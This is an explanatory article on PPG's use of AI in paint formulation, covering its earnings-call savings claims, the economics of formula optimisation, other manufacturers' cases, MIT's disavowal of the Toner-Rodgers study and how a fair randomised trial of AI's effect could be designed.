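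PPG may prefer not to patent DC7020's recipe, because a patent would have to disclose enough for other chemists to make the clearcoat. If PPG has applied, the application might not be public yet. US law lets a company file up to a year after a product goes on sale, and the patent office normally publishes applications 18 months after filing. An application from spring 2026 could stay confidential until autumn 2027.

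## Savings, speed and use at PPG and other manufacturers

PPG has given investors only rough figures for how much it has earned from AI. Chief executive Tim Knavish said on the company's earnings call of 28 January 2026 that PPG had launched one AI-developed product, a refinish clearcoat (evidently DC7020). It had also used AI to optimise 50 existing formulas now on the market. He said AI had "delivered millions to the bottom line" but was "not yet material to the company".

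### The January figures

When John Roberts, an analyst at Mizuho, asked how extensive the work was, Knavish said PPG had "launched another 50 products already". He then explained that these were existing products whose performance and cost PPG had used AI to improve, so his answer does not mean that PPG has 51 AI-developed products. Near the end of the call, Laurence Alexander of Jefferies asked whether PPG could yet see a return on its AI spending. Knavish replied with the savings figure, and this time called the 50 items formulas.

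The pace of the work is unclear. Knavish said PPG had optimised the 50 formulas "since we made that first announcement", but he didn't date the announcement. If he meant the DC7020 launch in May 2025, PPG was finishing about six formulas a month. But earlier in the call he listed PPG's first AI-formulated refinish product among things it had done "just this quarter", which would mean late 2025 and a pace at least twice as fast. He was probably speaking loosely, because DC7020 had already been on sale for months.

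"Millions" is also vague. The table below assumes $5 million and compares it with other PPG figures. EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, calculated here by multiplying PPG's sales by the 19% margin Knavish gave. The restructuring figure is from PPG's results release on Business Wire, and the quarterly profit is from dpa-AFX's *PPG Industries Inc. Q3 Profit Rises* (2026).

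| PPG figure | Amount | $5 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Net sales, 2025 | $15.9 billion | 0.03% |
| Segment EBITDA, 2025 | about $3.0 billion | 0.2% |
| Capital spending, 2025 | about $780 million | 0.6% |
| Net profit, third quarter of 2026 | $473 million | 1.1% |
| Restructuring savings, 2025 | $75 million | 7% |

Even $9 million in savings would be less than 0.06% of PPG's sales. The company saved far more by restructuring in 2025, and it expected restructuring to save another $50 million in 2026.

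Savings that are "not yet material" could still be in the tens of millions of dollars, though "millions" suggests a smaller sum. Auditors often treat about 5% of a company's annual pre-tax profit as a starting point for what is material, which for PPG would be around $100 million. Knavish didn't say whether the savings were for one year or for the whole period since the work began.

He also didn't say what PPG had spent to get them. He told Alexander that AI was part of the reason for PPG's higher operating and capital expenses, and PPG's capital spending for 2025 included "digital and AI capabilities" along with aerospace and other projects. PPG hasn't published how much of this spending went to AI, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the programme has paid for itself. Knavish said the early signs were very favourable and forecast a very good return.

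PPG doesn't publish sales or profit for individual products, so the contribution of its DC7020 clearcoat is unknown. Its total refinish sales don't show how well DC7020 is selling, because other things affected them more. They fell in all four quarters from the third of 2025 to the second of 2026, by a double-digit percentage in three of them. Knavish blamed distributors running down their stocks and a drop in accident claims after insurance premiums rose. He also said PPG was winning refinish customers from rivals, which he credited mostly to PPG's productivity tools.

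### Later calls in 2026

In PPG's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 29 April, Knavish said the company was using AI "to optimize products to drive reductions in our raw material costs". He gave no new savings figure or count of formulas. Cutting these costs had become more urgent because the war in Iran had raised the price of raw materials, energy and transport. PPG expected its cost of goods sold to rise by a mid-single-digit percentage for the rest of the year, and planned to raise its own prices to cover the increase.

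The software vendor VectorShift's transcript of the 29 July call doesn't mention AI formulation, though part of Knavish's prepared remarks appears to be missing.

### Optimising a formula and developing a product

To develop a product, chemists start from a brief and may not know whether any recipe can meet it. To optimise one, they start from a recipe that already sells and look for a cheaper or better version. When the aim is lower cost, the problem is to find the ingredient shares $x_i$ that minimise

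$$\text{cost per kg} = \sum_i c_i x_i \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i x_i = 1, \quad f_j(x) \ge s_j \ \text{for every property } j$$

where $c_i$ is the price of ingredient $i$ per kilogram, $f_j(x)$ is the predicted value of a property such as gloss, and $s_j$ is the level the specification requires. For a property where lower is better, such as drying time, the inequality points the other way.

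Suppose a clearcoat costs $4.00 a kilogram to make, and 5% of its weight is a resin that costs $9 a kilogram. Replacing that resin with a $5 one would cut the clearcoat's cost by $0.20 a kilogram. If PPG made 500,000 kilograms a year, it would save $100,000 annually. Fifty such changes would save $5 million a year, so PPG could reach Knavish's "millions" without a dramatic improvement in any one formula.

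Prediction models are better suited to optimising existing paints than to developing new ones. An optimised recipe is close to ones the company has already tested, where predictions are most reliable, and the laboratory can compare it directly with the current product. The team still has to test the new version, and customers in some industries may have to approve it again, but if it fails, the company can keep selling the old one. Fifty optimised formulas are therefore weaker evidence that AI can find recipes chemists would miss than 50 new products would be. The optimised formulas may still be worth more money, because each product already has buyers.

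Cheaper recipes can reduce the margin by which a product exceeds its specification. If the specification requires a gloss of at least 88 and the old clearcoat averages 91, a program that minimises cost will tend to move the average down towards 88. If batches vary with a standard deviation of 1 unit, lowering the average from 91 to 89 raises the share that fall below the limit from about one in 740 to about one in six. A sensible optimisation therefore requires a margin above the specification, and the cost of any extra rejected batches should be subtracted from the savings. Knavish said PPG was optimising for performance as well as cost, but did not say how many of the 50 products had become better, cheaper or both.

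Changes in raw material prices can also make the savings look larger or smaller than they are. If prices fall by 5%, the clearcoat in the example costs $3.61 with its new recipe, $0.39 less than the old recipe cost a year earlier. But the old recipe would now cost $3.80, so the new one saves only $0.19. If prices rise by 10%, the new recipe costs $4.18, more than the old one cost a year earlier, but it still saves $0.22 because the old one would now cost $4.40. PPG would need to price both recipes on the same day to separate the effect of the new recipe from the effect of price changes. It hasn't explained how it calculated its savings.

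Paint companies reformulated products to save money long before they used AI. In April Knavish mentioned formula optimisation as part of PPG's cost-cutting in European house paints, without saying whether AI was involved. Chemists would probably have found some of the savings on the 50 formulas without AI, though perhaps later. PPG hasn't estimated how much more it saved, or how much sooner, by using AI.

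### What PPG says about its chemists

When Chemical Processing visited PPG's research centre, Jun Deng, who leads work on refinish clearcoats, said that some newer chemists don't understand the value of AI. Her team shows them how it can help screen formulations, and she said they gain confidence when they see verifiable results.

Their doubts may be reasonable. A chemist who hasn't seen a model's past predictions can't know how often it is wrong, and the best way to find out is to compare some predictions with real panels. Deng's account suggests that PPG does roughly this. The magazine didn't quote any of the doubters, so it is unclear whether they distrust the predictions, find the software awkward or prefer to learn at the bench.

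Members of the science and technology group repeatedly told the magazine that AI speeds up their work without taking anyone's job. Keith Moquin said PPG will always need people because the work is so complex. This is the company's own view, given to a journalist visiting its site, and the article includes no figures for hiring, staff numbers or projects per chemist.

Whether faster work reduces jobs depends partly on how many projects PPG takes on. If AI cut the hours needed for each project by 30%, PPG would need about 43% more projects (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43) to keep everyone busy. Knavish said in January that PPG had AI development projects in virtually all its businesses, which is consistent with the company taking on more projects, though he didn't say whether the total number had grown.

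The research group's assurances aren't a promise about the whole company, which has been cutting other jobs. In April Knavish mentioned reductions in back-office staff costs and the planned closure of four European plants, but he didn't link either to AI.

AI could eventually make it harder to train new chemists. PPG relies on experienced chemists to set sensible limits for its models, and chemists learn those limits partly by making bad paint. If software rules out most bad recipes before anyone mixes them, newer chemists may get less of that experience. PPG hasn't reported this problem, and a company could avoid it by having trainees make some of the rejected recipes.

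Enthusiasm for AI is weaker outside the laboratory. Jonathan Katz, who wrote the Chemical Processing article, found "watchful restraint" among people who run chemical plants, and some of them reported less impressive results. He thinks workers outside research won't trust AI until it has more measurable successes there.

### Cases at other manufacturers

PPG was one of several companies in the *Wall Street Journal* article. According to NAM's digest, manufacturers told the newspaper that AI was letting them "speed-run" an often slow product development process. The digest gives no development times to support this. Its only number is the halving of drying time for PPG's paint.

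NAM's other example is 3M, which used AI to create a sanding disc that "optimizes dust collection and grinding performance". These two goals probably conflict, as drying time and gloss do in a clearcoat, because the holes that let a vacuum draw dust away also leave less abrasive surface. 3M could show an improvement by running the new disc and its predecessor on the same sander and comparing the material removed per minute, the share of dust captured and how long each disc lasts, but NAM reports no such measurements.

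Coatings suppliers have published a little more, though they too mostly assess their own work:

| Company | What AI helped with | Reported result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPG | DC7020 clearcoat | Drying time cut in half | PPG |
| 3M | Sanding disc | No figures in NAM's digest | 3M |
| DyStar | Silicone defoamer | Strong candidates within four months, after nearly a year of dead ends | DyStar |
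| Dow | Rating wall paints from painters' comments | Same best paint as an expert chose | Dow |

Only DyStar's result concerns development speed, and it comes from one project with no comparison project. DyStar brought in its custom GPT after the project had stalled. A before-and-after comparison therefore tends to overstate the tool's effect, because some stalled projects recover without help.

Knavish told Roberts that PPG's formulation AI sets it apart from competitors and that PPG was "definitely out front", though he was only guessing at what the others were doing. At least one rival, Axalta, has also trained models on data from its own past formulas. Nobody has published a comparison of the two companies' systems.

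### A disavowed study of a materials laboratory

For a few months, one study seemed to provide the independent evidence that these company accounts lack. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which claimed to describe an AI tool at a US company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, the paper credited the tool with increases of 44% in new materials, 39% in patent filings and 17% in product innovations, compared with teams without it.

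The paper spread quickly. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists *The Economist* and the *Wall Street Journal* among the outlets that cited it, and says the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service also referred to it. The paper appealed to readers because it seemed to compare scientists with and without AI inside a real company and to follow the results through to products.

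MIT disavowed the paper on 16 May 2025. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), the university said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. It had asked for the paper to be marked as withdrawn from the public site where Toner-Rodgers had posted it, and had contacted the journal that was considering it. MIT didn't name him but said the author was no longer at the university.

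Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in a footnote, had reported concerns about the paper to the university. In the same statement, they said nobody should rely on its findings in academic or public discussion. MIT kept the details of its review confidential, citing student privacy laws, so the statement doesn't explain exactly what was wrong with the data.

Any article that still uses the 44% figure is relying on data that MIT rejects. Because the data are unreliable, the study is not evidence for or against AI's usefulness in materials laboratories, and its numbers aren't even a rough guide to the size of any effect.

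More reliable research covers parts of the development process. The review of self-driving laboratories by Adesiji and colleagues and IBM's electrolyte project both draw on physical or simulated experiments with stated methods, and they make it plausible that AI reduces laboratory work. But neither covers a group of commercial projects from brief to finished product, and a team that makes fewer test panels can still spend most of its time waiting for weathering tests.

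### How to measure the effect fairly

PPG or another large paint maker could measure the effect of AI by choosing at random which projects use it. If managers choose, they may give AI to the projects with the best data or the easiest targets, which would make AI look more effective than it is. Each project would need a written specification before the random assignment, and the technicians who test the panels shouldn't know which recipes came from the AI group.

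The trial would need more than a handful of projects. For a fair chance (80%) of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, the number of projects in each group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of project lengths and $\delta$ is the time saved. If projects take 18 months on average with a standard deviation of 6, detecting a saving of a quarter (4.5 months) takes about 28 projects in each group. If AI halved the time, seven or eight in each would be enough.

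PPG had finished only one AI-developed product by January 2026, so a trial of new products would take years. A trial of optimisation is much more realistic, because PPG put 50 optimised formulas on the market in a short time, about as many as the larger trial would need in total. PPG could assign half of the next 56 formulas to chemists working with the models and half to chemists working without them.

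Some chemists would probably work in both groups and carry ideas from one to the other, which would make AI look less useful than it is. The company could instead introduce the tools to whole teams in random order and compare teams that have the tools with teams still waiting for them.

The results must include projects that fail. Here are two invented groups of ten projects each:

| | With AI | Without AI |
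|---|---|---|
| Successful projects | 6 | 8 |
| Average length of every project, successful or not | 12 months | 15 months |
| Total project time | 120 months | 150 months |
| Project time per successful product | 20 months | 18.75 months |

The AI group's finished products took a fifth less time to develop, but when unfinished projects are included, the group used more project time for each product it delivered. Knavish's figure of 50 is similarly incomplete because it counts only formulas that reached the market, and PPG hasn't said how many attempts it dropped.

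Estimates of savings should also include the labour spent preparing the data. If a company spends 60 person-years digitising records and building models, and AI then saves half a person-year on each project, it breaks even after 120 projects. If AI saves a tenth of a person-year, as it might on a small reformulation, the company needs 600 projects. PPG spent several years on its digital twins, so its first product alone can't have saved enough labour to offset much of that work. However, not all of the work should be counted against formulation, because PPG's scientists also use the digitised records to look up old experiments.

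Finally, an independent auditor should be able to check the original records, including start and end dates, test results and abandoned projects. The company could still keep its recipes secret. MIT's doubts about the Toner-Rodgers paper began with the source of its data, and an auditor with access to the original records could have settled that question before anyone cited the results.
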